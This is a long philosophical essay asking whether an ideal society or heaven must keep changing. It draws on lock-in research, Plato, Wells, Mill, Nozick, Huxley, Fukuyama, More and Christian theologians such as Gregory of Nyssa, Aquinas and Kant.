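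They are more confident about storing values and defending the institution than about keeping AI systems loyal and preventing drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up progress altogether. Lasting for trillions of years would be harder, because the civilisation would have to leave Earth, which would require new technology.

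History is weaker evidence against permanent regimes than it seems. Invasion, ageing rulers, new technology and rebellion have brought down governments, but a world government with AI officials at technological maturity might face none of these. Ageing may matter less than people assume, though. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

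They add that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the society has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 10,000 years and is almost certain to do so within 100,000. But the same reasoning applies to anything that might end the lock-in. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its annual risk of failure below about 1 in 1.4 million. Engineers can achieve that for stored data, but nobody has shown that it can be done for a whole civilisation.

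### Competition and evolution

Competition with rivals might prevent a society from staying the same. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, although nobody had decided that humanity should live this way.

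Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make life worse. Independent powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. If none of these happens, it is hard to see how people could choose their future. If the chance of a world government is 20 per cent, the chance of agreement without one is 30 per cent, and the chance of strong defence without either is 40 per cent, then the chance that none of them happens is about 34 per cent. The chance of an evolutionary future is at least that high, since a world government might also collapse or choose not to interfere.

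Small groups can make agreements work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the arrangement themselves, and it stopped competition from depleting the fish.

Competition doesn't guarantee endless change either. Assadi notes that if technology stops improving, the most competitive practices may stay the same too, and everyone may have to keep following them. The result would be a static society that nobody designed and perhaps nobody liked. Competition could also change its inhabitants' values before then. Assadi mentions Nick Bostrom's extreme case, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. People who worry about "value erosion" fear this kind of loss, although Assadi leaves open how good or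 bad an evolutionary future would be.

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues against Bostrom's solved world, a "plastic" utopia where people can reshape almost anything at will. He observes that evolution needs only heritable traits that affect how fast things reproduce. If an AI could copy itself and pass on a stable design, its copies would spread as long as they multiplied faster than they perished. Even beings with no interest in reproduction would then have to compete with them for space and energy. Someone who wanted to reshape a mountain might find that many other superintelligences had different plans for it.

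He suspects that futures without such competition are unstable, because one fast-growing lineage is enough to restart it. A lineage that began with a billionth of a society's resources and grew 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else would have half of them in about 2,100 years. Schwitzgebel doesn't predict constant war, since evolution can also favour cooperation, loyalty and even artistic taste. But life would contain difficult and important things to do, so boredom would not be a serious problem.

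Finnveden and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. Their lasting institution has to stop rival lineages while they are still small, and it has about two thousand years to notice the one in the example. They also suggest that values may matter less to competition once AI systems are equally good at acquiring resources whatever their final goals. A being that wanted to fill the galaxy with paintings could spend a million years expanding as ruthlessly as its rivals and start painting afterwards. But it would eventually have to stop expanding, and any rival that hadn't stopped would then have the advantage. The feasibility of lasting stasis therefore depends heavily on whether one power, or a firm agreement between several, is in place before competition gets going, because it may be too late to stop competitors that have already spread across many star systems.

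### Stasis through entrenched power

A society could also stop changing because the people at the top had become impossible to remove. The essayist Rudolf Laine argues that AI could cause this by replacing human labour, even if everyone remained materially comfortable. At present, rich people can't easily hire exceptionally talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to a mission of their own. If money could buy any number of brilliant AI workers, those who already had factories, data centres and money could outdo any newcomer.

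Ordinary people would lose their main source of power at the same time. Governments now have practical reasons to educate and protect their citizens, whose work makes the country strong and who can strike if they are badly treated. A government that ran on machines would not have these reasons, and though it might still pay everyone a generous income, it would do so only out of benevolence. In Laine's hopeful version, society resembles a richer, more unequal and extremely static Norway, where people matter to the wider world only because of what they or their relatives did before AGI arrived.

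The economy of such a society needn't be static. If one family has 1,000 times as much wealth as another and both fortunes grow by 10 per cent a year, after a century each is nearly 14,000 times as rich, but the first still has 1,000 times as much as the second. Technology, art and daily life might have changed completely while the ranking of families stayed the same.

This depends on fortunes growing at equal rates, but owners make bad investments, divide their property among heirs, and spend it on luxuries. Over enough centuries, small differences would reorder the ranking, though probably only among families that started out wealthy. Governments could also redistribute wealth. Laine doubts that they would, citing a history of inequality which found that large reductions came only from total war, revolution, the collapse of states or pandemics. But in those societies redistribution was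 expensive for the rich. In a very rich society, a tiny share of the largest fortunes could make everyone else much better off.

A society that stops changing because it has found the best way to live would change again if it learned of a better one, whereas people in Laine's society might know of a better arrangement and be unable to bring it about. From outside, the two could look identical, with calm streets, comfortable homes and the same families in charge for ten thousand years. Asking what would happen if most inhabitants changed their minds would reveal more than asking whether they were satisfied. Satisfaction might not distinguish the two because, as Laine notes, most people at the bottom of feudal societies accepted their place.

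Stasis that begins as a sincere judgment can also turn into stasis that serves the people in power. A society might conclude that it had found the best way to live and appoint guardians to protect that way of life. The guardians would gain power and status from the belief that no improvement was possible, and would control the measurements that supported that belief. If someone later found a mistake in the society's values, the guardians would have the authority to correct it but also the most to lose by doing so.

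## What have utopian thinkers said about change?

Plato entrusted his ideal city to a class he called guardians. In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, philosophers rule, soldiers protect the city, and everyone else farms, trades or makes things. Plato thought this was the best arrangement a city could have, so he believed any change would make it worse. He wanted the guardians to be especially strict about new styles of music, because he thought they eventually lead to new laws. He reasoned the same way about the gods, arguing that a perfect being could change only for the worse and so wouldn't change at all.

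Of the five things that can stop changing, Plato fixes the city's institutions and values, and much of its people's daily experience. The rulers use a mathematical calculation to decide when citizens should have children, and one day an error in it will set off change. Their less able successors will neglect education and quarrel, and the city will decline into rule by soldiers, then rule by the rich, then democracy and finally tyranny. Plato's city is an unstable fixed point, because a small disturbance can send it further and further off course.

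In a later dialogue, the *Laws*, Plato allowed some exploration. The city would always have 5,040 households, but officials would spend ten years testing and correcting its rules for sacrifices and dances. After that, a rule could change only if all the officials, all the people and all the oracles agreed. A few citizens over 50 could also travel abroad to study other cities and report back. But a traveller who came home corrupted and then interfered with the laws could be executed, which gave travellers a reason not to recommend changes.

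### Popper's objection to blueprints

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper accused Plato of wanting to stop all political change. He also objected to rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint, because this takes concentrated power, and powerful planners tend to silence the complaints that would show them their mistakes. They also change so many things at once that they can't tell which change caused which result. If a government changes ten laws together and life gets slightly worse, nine of the changes might still have been good.

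Popper preferred piecemeal reform, which deals with the worst evils one at a time and checks the results. This approach works well when each law has its own separate effect. When laws work only in combination, though, it can get stuck at a local optimum, as hill climbing does. Popper allowed reforms as large as replacing a whole school system, but even that reform would fail on its own if the new schools worked only alongside new kinds of jobs.

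Scholars disagree about whether Plato meant his city as a political plan. Socrates, the main speaker in the *Republic*, says the city may exist only as a pattern in heaven that people can use to order their own lives. If that is all Plato meant, Popper's warnings about planners don't apply to the *Republic*. Either way, Plato assumed that perfection leaves no room for change.

### Wells's world state

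H. G. Wells thought a utopia could no longer isolate itself as Plato's city and Thomas More's island had. He argued that an epidemic, a foreign economy or an invading army would eventually get into any state, however well designed, and that new inventions such as flying machines favoured the invader. His modern utopia therefore covers a whole planet. With no rival states to force it to adapt, a world state needs some other source of change.

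Wells based his answer on a theory of why states stagnate. He called people who create new things "poietic" and people who are good at running existing things "kinetic". (He also used "kinetic" to describe his utopia as a whole.) In his account, poietic people found a state, and kinetic people gradually replace them because experimenters are bad at following precedent. The state then runs smoothly but can't adapt until revolution or defeat gives poietic people another chance. In the language of search, the state shifts from exploration to exploitation and can't shift back when conditions change.

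To prevent this, Wells gave control of the world to a voluntary order called the samurai. Any reasonably healthy and capable adult over 25 can join by following a strict Rule. Members may not drink or gamble. They must spend at least a week alone in the wilderness every year, and every month they must read a book published in the last five years. At least a tenth of the supreme assembly must come from outside the order, on the theory that sin and laxness teach a kind of wisdom that rulers need. These outsiders resemble the newcomers in March's model of organisations, who keep everyone from settling on the same beliefs.

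In H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia*, the world state and its ruling order, the samurai, are permanent, but knowledge, customs and even basic concepts keep changing. Wells saw no reason to think that even logic was in its final form. Change comes mainly from the differences between individuals, whose "fertilising conflict" he considered the point of personal life. He complained that earlier utopias contained healthy, well-dressed crowds but hardly any distinct people.

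Wells's explanation of stagnation is more convincing than his remedy. A Rule that demands so much self-discipline would attract orderly people and put off many of the experimenters he wanted to protect, and people outside the order cannot vote. The state also lets people have children only if they meet standards of health, age and financial independence. Officials setting these standards would decide which kinds of individuality to encourage, and they might easily mistake an unfamiliar talent for a defect.

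### Mill's economy without growth

Wells pictured his utopia as one stage in a long ascent. Half a century earlier, John Stuart Mill had asked whether people could keep improving after their economy stopped growing. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he accepted that wealth can't increase without limit, so every growing economy must eventually reach a "stationary state". He thought the richest countries would reach it soon if inventions stopped and they could no longer invest their spare capital abroad.

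Earlier economists had dreaded the stationary state. Adam Smith assumed that most people would be poor unless wealth was increasing. Mill replied that growth doesn't protect the poor either if the population grows faster, and that people who limited their numbers could keep their standard of living whether or not the economy grew. He expected the stationary state to be a considerable improvement on the England of his day, where people trampled and elbowed one another to get ahead. He hoped for a society in which nobody was poor, nobody wanted to be richer, and nobody feared that others would push them down. He thought limits on inheritance would help bring this about. He also wanted to leave some land wild and give people room to be alone.

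In Mill's model, the amount of capital and the number of people stay fixed, while knowledge, morals and what he called "the Art of Living" keep improving. He thought they would improve faster once people stopped worrying about money. Industry could advance too, with inventions shortening the working day instead of increasing output. If efficiency rose by 1 per cent a year and output stayed the same, a 60-hour week would shrink to 30 hours after 70 years and to about 8 after 200. Eventually almost no work would be left to save, and further progress would have to come from how people used their time.

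People might not use the extra leisure well. Mill wrote that coarse minds need coarse stimuli, and that struggling for riches is better than letting one's energies "rust and stagnate". His stationary state therefore depends on people who already care about something besides money. If most discoveries come from people trying to get ahead of their neighbours, removing that motive would slow the improvement he hoped for, but if most come from curiosity, extra leisure would speed it up. Mill gave no evidence to settle this, but his distinction between growth and improvement holds either way. This distinction is also why he could welcome a stationary economy and still criticise China, in *On Liberty*, for having become stationary in its customs and ideas.

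### Nozick's framework for utopias

Unlike Wells and Mill, who each described one society for everyone, the American philosopher Robert Nozick denied that any one society could be best for all. His starting point, as the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) summarises it, is that people differ, so one person's ideal world won't be exactly the same as another's.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, imagined that people could invent any world they liked and fill it with inhabitants, who could leave for worlds they had invented themselves. I might invent a world where everyone serves me, but the others would soon leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it can do better by going elsewhere. The nearest real-life equivalent is many communities that anyone may found, join or leave, with rules as strict or as egalitarian as their members like. A minimal state above them protects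 people from force, theft and fraud. According to Reason's review of the book, Nozick wanted to show that rational utopians would choose this framework.

Nozick contrasted two ways of finding good communities. A designer works out the best one and builds it, while a filter starts with many candidates and removes those that fail. He thought filters suited people who know too little to design a society. In his framework, people leave bad communities, which then shrink or close, and others copy the successful ones. The framework stays fixed, while people's choices change everything within it. Like Mill's experiments in living, it lets a society explore without everyone having to change at once.

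The filter selects for communities that keep their members, which may not be the best ones. Leaving can mean losing one's friends, and someone raised in a closed community may not know what else exists. New communities can also be hard to start. Suppose 1,000 people would be happier in a town with its own orchestra, but it takes at least 800 residents to support one. Each would move if the others did, so they may all stay where they are.

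The framework also permits stasis. If people's tastes stayed the same and everyone found a community that suited them, nobody would have a reason to move again. Movement would resume only if new generations arrived, new ideas emerged or tastes changed.

Another of Nozick's arguments shows how hard it can be to keep a society static while leaving people free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains it with his example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose a society has the distribution of income that it considers just. Then a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up $250,000 richer. The government has to interfere to restore the original distribution, and it will have to interfere again when people's spending next changes it. Nozick was arguing about justice, but a society that wanted to keep its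 distribution of wealth unchanged would face the same problem. A society that only guaranteed everyone a minimum income would have far less to correct.

Keeping the framework itself fixed may also be difficult. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Nozick's minimal state is more like a company than a government. It has clients and a board of directors but no elections or legislature. Because it is a monopoly, competition doesn't restrain it, and Nozick mentions no constitutional limits that would. It is unclear who could stop the company if it favoured some communities over others.

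### Stability in *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that stays stable by controlling what people want. The World State grows people in bottles, conditions them to like the jobs they will do, and gives them a drug called soma whenever they feel unhappy. Its institutions and values never change, and its rulers keep most new knowledge from spreading. The rulers do allow constant novelty in entertainment, as long as it keeps people buying things. They approve a new game, for example, only if it needs at least as much equipment as the most complicated existing one.

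One of the rulers, Mustapha Mond, used to be a physicist. He says science is dangerous, so the state keeps it "chained and muzzled". He suppresses a brilliant biology paper because it might persuade people that life has some purpose beyond happiness, such as greater knowledge. The state also leaves thousands of plans for labour-saving machines unused.

Mond's society has nevertheless done some exploring. It once shortened the working day in Ireland to four hours, but people only became restless and took more soma. It also filled Cyprus with 22,000 of its most intelligent citizens, who were fighting a civil war within six years. Both experiments tested ways of keeping people content and orderly, and neither could show whether those were the right aims. People who begin to ask that question go to live on remote islands with others like themselves. Mond calls them lucky, since the islands have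 the most interesting people in the world. The islanders could run small experiments of the kind that benefit a whole society, but nobody outside the islands ever learns the results.

Huxley invented the outcomes of these experiments, so they aren't evidence about real people. But any society determined to keep its present values would have the same reason as Mond to suppress research, even if the findings were true and otherwise harmless.

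### James at Chautauqua

In the 1890s, the American psychologist and philosopher William James visited Chautauqua, a lakeside summer community in New York State that had lectures, music and sports, and no crime or poverty. He went for a day but liked it so much that he stayed for a week. When he left, he was surprised to find himself thinking "Ouf! What a relief!" and longing for something savage. He described the visit in his essay "What Makes a Life Significant".

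At Chautauqua, James missed danger and struggle, not change. Chautauqua had new lectures all the time without either, and a mountain can be dangerous to climb even if it has stayed the same for thousands of years. He later noticed the courage of ordinary labourers and concluded that a significant life combines effort with an ideal. He thought the ideal had to contain some novelty, but only for the person who holds it, since one person's dull routine can be new and exciting to another. On this view, a society could stay much the same while every new generation found it full of challenges.

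In *Utopia*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that the planners of Chautauqua could have satisfied James by adding an hour of struggle a day. People would know that someone had arranged the struggle for their benefit, so it would feel fake. Her co-host, Robin Hanson, adds that the struggle has to be how people get what they want. Making them queue for a boat they could have had immediately doesn't meet that condition, because the planners are working to prevent what they are trying to do.

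This is a problem for a paradise that has to invent its own difficulties. It seems less serious for games like golf, whose players know that someone made up the rules and still care about winning. James's evidence is also slight, since it comes from one man's week in a place designed for holidays. As Hanson observes, people often enjoy visiting places where they wouldn't want to live.

### Fukuyama and the end of history

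The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested in "The End of History?" (1989) that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. In that case, there could still be wars and elections, and technology and the economy would keep changing, but people would no longer come up with better basic principles for their political institutions.

In a 1992 book, Fukuyama gave two reasons why history had moved in this direction. Science gives an advantage to countries with modern economies, which tend to become more alike. People also want others to recognise their worth, and he thought that democracy satisfies this desire better than rule by kings or dictators because it recognises everyone equally. The desire for recognition might also bring the end of history to an end, because some people want to be recognised as superior. Business, sport and mountaineering may be enough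 for many of them, but Fukuyama feared that people with no just cause left to fight for might fight against justice for the sake of the struggle. He had already suggested in 1989 that "centuries of boredom" might start history again.

Ten years after the original essay, Fukuyama decided that his argument had a different weakness. He thought history couldn't end while science continued, because biotechnology might change human nature, on which his case for democracy depended. Mond had suppressed biology for much the same reason. If institutions suit people only as they are now, a society that can redesign people can't assume that its institutions are final. It can limit research to protect its institutions, or allow the research and accept that the institutions may have to change.

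### Perpetual progress in place of utopia

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, mostly expect and welcome such changes. The philosopher Max More gave an early statement of this outlook in *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times. The 1996 version begins with "Boundless Expansion" (More, 1996), which the 1998 version replaces with "Perpetual Progress" (More, 1998). In *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, an email to other members of the movement, he explained that the old name had made people think of growth for its own sake and of paving over the universe. Like Mill, he wanted to separate improvement from growth, but unlike Mill, he expected both to continue.

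Max More proposes "extropia" as an alternative to utopia. He describes it as an open, evolving framework in which people form whatever institutions they prefer. Members of a community may agree to restrictive rules as long as they are free to leave. This is close to Nozick's framework, but More also treats laws and economic systems as means that people may replace. He thinks reforms should be piecemeal and voluntary, as Popper recommended, with many experiments running at once. Of the five things that could stop changing, More fixes only a value, the commitment to improvement.

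In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More (2013) complains that critics keep accusing transhumanists of wanting a perfect society. The philosopher Don Ihde, for example, called their supposed goal "The Idol of Paradise". More argues that perfection would be static, whereas he wants a process that never ends. He doesn't expect this process to remove all danger, conflict or struggle.

A process of improvement needs a standard of what counts as better. One member of the movement objected that the first principle treated progress too simply, and suggested "self-actualisation" instead. More (2000), in *Re: Extropian principles, let's have a look*, answered that a person could actualise a vicious or completely lazy self, which wouldn't be progress. He also said "progress" was open enough for people to interpret in their own way. That openness avoids dogma, but two communities could move in opposite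 directions for a thousand years and both call it progress.

### Can any society be good enough?

*Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) defines extropia as a set of "ever-receding stretch goals for society". Goals like these can make people feel they are getting nowhere. Suppose life in a society is worth 100 and people always aim for 20 per cent more than they have. When life is worth 1,000, it will be ten times as good, but people will have gone from 20 short of their goal to 200 short. Judged against the goal, they will have made no progress, because it is always 20 per cent above what they have.

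If "good enough" means that no improvement is possible, a society that can always improve is never good enough, but this is true by definition and gives no one a reason to be unhappy. People more often mean that something meets a standard. A house can be good enough to live in even though its owner plans to repair the roof. This seems to be what More means when he says that people can affirm their present worth while trying to become better. But he adds that self-esteem can't mean self-satisfaction, because a probing mind can always imagine a better self.

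A commitment to improvement is more worrying if it makes people keep putting off the benefits. In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of wine that gets better for ever and belongs to someone who will never die. The owner would always gain by waiting another day, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine. A society could make the same mistake by devoting each generation to preparing a better life for the next. It can avoid this by enjoying most of what it has along the way. If investing a fifth of its income each year makes that income grow by 2 per cent a year, people can spend the other four-fifths, which will also grow by 2 per cent a year.

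More also values "conserving what works for as long as it works" and changing what people can improve, so his principle doesn't require change when nothing better is available. If a society had reached the global optimum, and its members knew it, following this principle would mean leaving everything as it was. More would deny that this could happen, since people can always imagine something better. But people can also imagine things that physics doesn't allow, such as being in two places at once, and even a better life that is possible might not be worth what people had to give up to reach it.

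## What do religions say about change in paradise?

Max More thought a perfect society would have to be static, so he chose endless progress instead. Christian theologians have disagreed since at least the third century about whether paradise is static. Unlike the planners of earthly utopias, they believed they already knew that the best thing was God, but they still had to explain why people who had God for ever would never tire of him.

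### Souls that had had enough

Origen, a theologian from Alexandria (c. 185–253), taught that God first created minds that did nothing but contemplate him. Nearly all of them turned away and became angels, human souls or demons, depending on how far they fell. His later opponents understood him to mean that the minds turned away because they had grown tired of contemplating God. The Greek word for this was *koros*, the feeling of having eaten too much. Origen also linked *psyche*, the Greek for "soul", to a word for cooling, as if a soul were a mind whose love of God had gone cold.

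It is hard to tell how much of this Origen believed. Most of his main book survives only in a Latin translation by an admirer who softened its more daring passages, and the emperor Justinian chose many of the surviving Greek extracts to condemn them.

If minds could tire of God once, they could tire of him again after returning, and paradise would be one stage in an endless cycle. Over endless ages, even a small chance of tiring in each age would be enough to keep the cycle going. In his commentary on Paul's letter to the Romans, Origen answered that love would keep the minds with God the second time. This leaves it unclear why love didn't keep them there the first time.

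In one of the Greek extracts, Origen says that God's power must be finite, because God couldn't understand himself if it were infinite. Minds contemplating a finite God might eventually see all there was to see, which suggests how satiety could happen.

Gregory, a fourth-century bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, denied that God's goodness has any limit. In *Life of Moses*, he argues that good things are limited only by their opposites, as death limits life and darkness limits light. *Imagine That* (2016), a paper on Gregory's idea of eternal progress, explains that nothing outside God could limit him, so a limit on his goodness would have to be something within him that was opposed to goodness, which his nature excludes. People who want a share in this goodness therefore want something endless, and their desire has no natural end.

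The premise that only a thing's opposite can limit it is doubtful. The amount of water in a glass is limited by the size of the glass, not by an opposite such as fire. A person's kindness might likewise be finite just because there is only so much of it. Most Christians would accept that God is infinite, but they would probably need a different argument for it.

Gregory found his main example in the Book of Exodus. In *Moses and the Vision of God*, an English version of his commentary on the passage, he asks why Moses begs to see God after already speaking with him as a man speaks to a friend. God answers that no mortal can see his face, then puts Moses in a cleft in a rock and lets him see his back. Gregory thought each sight of God made Moses able to see more, and so made him want more. He took seeing God's back to mean following God, because a person following a guide sees the guide's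 back and would have to be walking the wrong way to see his face.

Theologians call this endless advance *epektasis*, from the Greek verb Paul used for "straining forward" to what lies ahead. Foster, introducing a selection from Gregory's book, says Gregory saw the spiritual life as this kind of race.

Gregory's answer to the problem of satiety depends on the soul's growth as well as God's infinity. A soul that didn't grow might be sated by an infinite God as quickly as by a finite one, just as a one-litre jug is full after one litre even when the water comes from an endless river. A jug that grew by a litre each time it filled up would hold more and more but never stay full.

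Gregory's paradise is static in one respect, because the blessed no longer waver in their commitment to the good. This steadiness lets them keep moving. Gregory noticed that God tells Moses to stand on the rock although Moses is supposed to be advancing, and concluded that standing still and moving could be the same thing. People climbing a sandhill take long strides but slide back, whereas people on firm rock make progress. Gregory also suggested that human perfection might consist in growing in goodness. If so, a soul that stopped growing at a very high level would be less perfect than one still growing at a lower level, which is hard to accept unless the growth itself has great value.

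### Seeing God outside time

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Italian theologian, thought the blessed would be completely satisfied. He held that perfect happiness is seeing God's essence directly with the mind, which theologians call the beatific vision. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* (book III, chapter 62), he argues that anyone who has this vision will have it for ever.

Aquinas argues in part that nobody who saw God could want to stop. People willingly give up a good thing only if they see something bad in it or think it keeps them from something better. The vision of God contains nothing bad, and nothing is better. The blessed also couldn't give it up by mistake, because seeing the highest truth rules out false judgements. Aquinas adds that the vision would not be perfect happiness if it were temporary. People love it more than anything else, so they would be sad if they knew it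 would end.

He then argues that the blessed can never get tired of looking at God. Nothing that we look at with wonder can become tiresome, he says, because we want to go on seeing it for as long as the wonder lasts. No created mind can fully comprehend God, so the blessed always look at God with wonder.

This requires a difference between seeing God and comprehending him, which Aquinas explains elsewhere using the example of a triangle. Someone who believes on the word of experts that its angles add up to two right angles knows the whole of that truth, but doesn't know it as well as someone who can prove it. Similarly, the blessed see the whole of God but never know him as well as he could be known.

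Endless wonder is hard to reconcile with complete satisfaction. Elsewhere, Aquinas describes wonder as what people feel when they see an effect and want to know its cause, which leads them to investigate. If the blessed wonder in this way, they still want to know something. Aquinas could answer that wonder in heaven is more like awe, as when someone looks at a mountain without trying to find anything out. But people get used to mountains, so he would have to explain why awe lasts when there is nothing more to discover.

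His account of time may help explain why nobody would tire of seeing God. The blog Musings of an Old Curmudgeon (2021) reprints the preceding chapter of the *Summa*, in which he says that the human mind acts in time when it deals with things in time, but shares in eternity when it deals with things above time. The vision of God is the clearest case. Someone may tire of a song on the hundredth hearing because they have already heard it 99 times. If the vision is a single act without earlier and later parts, it involves no such repetition.

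Aquinas allowed some movement in heaven. In an early work, he said that the blessed would move around in their resurrected bodies and refresh their sight with the variety of created things, while their vision of God stayed the same.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) objects to the idea that a person's vision of God in heaven never improves. He asks us to imagine that the apostle Paul had died when he first saw God, decades before his actual death. Paul became holier in those decades, and on the usual view holier people see God better. If the vision never improved, dying early would have left him with a lesser vision forever, and it would be hard to rejoice when a saint died.

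Growth in heaven solves this only if it is fast enough. Suppose Paul's holiness was 10 at his first vision and grew by 1 a year, reaching 40 when he died 30 years later. If he had died at the first vision instead, he would have needed to grow by at least 1 a year in heaven to reach 40 by the same date.

Pruss also denies that growth would disturb the rest Christians expect in heaven. He argues that reading a good book is one of the best ways to rest, even though the reader learns more with every page. He also thinks a perfectly virtuous person needn't be sad that greater happiness is still to come.

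### Happiness as progress

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought happiness that never increased would hardly be happiness. His *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason* (1714) concludes that even people who see God can't be completely happy, because God is infinite and nobody can know him entirely. Leibniz was glad of this. He thought that complete enjoyment, with nothing left to desire, would dull the mind, and that happiness should instead be perpetual progress to new pleasures and perfections.

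In a note from 1689 or 1690, *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World*, Leibniz applies the same idea to the whole universe. He says that staying in one state, however elevated, would be a stupor. He also rejects a world that repeats in cycles, because it would have no purpose. In his view, the universe grows towards maturity like a plant or an animal, but never fully matures or declines.

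Leibniz also believed that God had created the best possible world, and it is hard to see how the best world could get better. He could reply that God judged whole histories rather than single moments. But if improvement has no upper limit, no history is the best. A world worth 1 in the first age, 2 in the second and 3 in the third is always worth less than a world that starts at 2 and improves at the same rate, and that world is always worth less than one that starts at 3. In a letter of 1715, Leibniz said he couldn't yet prove whether the world always improves or is always equally perfect.

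Leibniz's theory of the mind offers another endless supply of things to learn. He thought that every soul perceives the entire universe, but mostly in a confused way, as people on a beach hear the roar of the sea without picking out the individual waves. A soul becomes more perfect as its perceptions become more distinct, and because he thought nature contained endless detail, this process would never finish. If he was right about nature, a finite society could have this kind of progress without looking at God.

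The American preacher Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758) made progress just as central. In *The End for Which God Created the World*, he compared perfect union with God to something at an infinite height, and the saints to something rising towards it at a steady speed for ever. However far they rise, they still have infinitely far to go. In a private notebook, Edwards argued that the saints must grow happier and holier because they will keep getting new ideas without losing the old ones.

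An article from the Reformed Fellowship, an American Calvinist organisation, argues that progress follows from being alive. The blessed will think, see things and enjoy one another's company, and the article calls it improbable that finite beings could do this for ever without growing in knowledge or love. It adds that a perfect child is a growing child. The comparison helps counter the claim that perfection and growth are incompatible, but children stop growing when they become adults, and nobody thinks this makes adults defective.

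### Kant's objections to rest and progress

Immanuel Kant argued in *The End of All Things* (1794) that neither a changeless eternity nor endless progress would satisfy us. If all change stopped, a person's last thought and feeling would stay fixed for ever, and nature would be "rigid and as it were petrified" (quoted in English in Theopolis Institute's *Kantian Eschatology*, 2017). Kant thought such a life would seem the same as annihilation, because thinking involves reflection, which takes time. He mentioned the traditional picture in which people in heaven always sing the same Hallelujah and people in hell always repeat the same lament.

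But if a person's state is always about to improve, their present state is always bad compared with the next one. Endless progress is therefore also an endless series of ills, and people can be content only if they expect to reach a final goal.

This was a change from what Kant had written six years earlier. Woo (2024), in *Examining a Late Development in Kant's Conception of Our Moral Life*, explains that Kant had argued that morality requires us to become perfect, that no one is perfect at any moment, and that we must therefore be immortal to keep getting closer. God, who is outside time, would see this endless progress as a completed whole. Critics have replied that God would then be overestimating people who always fall short. Woo thinks that Kant dropped the earlier account partly because it left people with no prospect of contentment, and that he later asked less of them. By 1797, he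 was saying that we have a duty to strive for perfection but not to reach it in this life.

According to *The idea of the end* (2021), some scholars read Kant's 1794 essay as disguised political criticism and others as mainly about immortality. The essay suggests a way to combine change with permanence. Kant says reason can only think of a life that keeps changing for the better while the person's underlying moral disposition stays the same. This resembles Gregory's man running on a rock, and also a fixed policy that keeps producing new actions.

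Kant's claim that a good state is bad if a better one will follow seems wrong about pleasure. Someone reading chapter 3 of Pruss's good book doesn't suffer just because chapter 4 is better. The claim is more plausible about duty. If people owe God perfection, being better than last year doesn't fulfil that duty. Gregory can avoid this problem by saying that people owe God growth, whereas Kant's earlier position set a goal that they could never reach.

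### Growing in virtue without being able to sin

Most philosophers of religion who now write about heaven seem to favour the idea that people keep growing there. Turner, in *Review of Paradise Understood*, describes Eric Silverman's argument that moral, aesthetic, intellectual and personal progress in paradise is compatible with traditional Christian beliefs. Moral progress is the hardest of these to explain, because Christians have traditionally also believed that people in heaven can't sin.

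Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, ask how people in heaven can be free yet unable to sin. They answer that people form their own characters through earlier free choices. A decent person can't bring themselves to torture a stranger for a small coin, though nobody is forcing them to refrain. People in heaven would be unable to commit any sin in the same way, but would still choose freely between good options. Pawl and Timpe (2017), in *Paradise and Growing in Virtue*, argue that such people could go on becoming more virtuous.

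A numerical scale shows that this isn't contradictory. Suppose anyone whose generosity is above 50 finds it impossible to steal. A person could enter heaven at 60 and grow to 70, 80 and beyond without ever being able to steal there. If generosity had a maximum of 100, the improvements would eventually have to become smaller and smaller, as in the series 60, 80, 90, 95.

*And All Shall Be Changed* argues that even where nobody is poor, afraid or ill, people need virtues in order to enjoy perfect conditions. For example, they need courage to enjoy being in God's full presence, and temperance to enjoy any pleasure for eternity. This is a good reason for the blessed to have virtues, but less clearly a reason for them to keep acquiring more, since someone with enough temperance to enjoy music for ever doesn't need more.

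*In Defence of Inactivity* argues that philosophers have rejected a static heaven too quickly. According to the paper, God's infinity wouldn't necessarily keep people interested, just as painting a wall doesn't become more worthwhile if the wall is infinitely long. Theologians have traditionally described God as perfectly simple, without parts, so it isn't obvious what there would be to learn. Learning a list of all the things God can do might be no more interesting than learning a list of all the numbers. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that people could keep becoming more united with God forever. The greatest possible union would be identity, so people who never became identical with God would approach him more and more slowly.

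Edwards's steadily rising saints avoid this last problem if closeness to God has no maximum, but not if the maximum is identity with God. The question about learning is harder to answer. The paper mentions one possible reply, that knowing God is like knowing a person rather than collecting facts. A couple married for 50 years may learn little new about each other and still enjoy each other's company. But if so, heaven would be good whether or not it kept improving.

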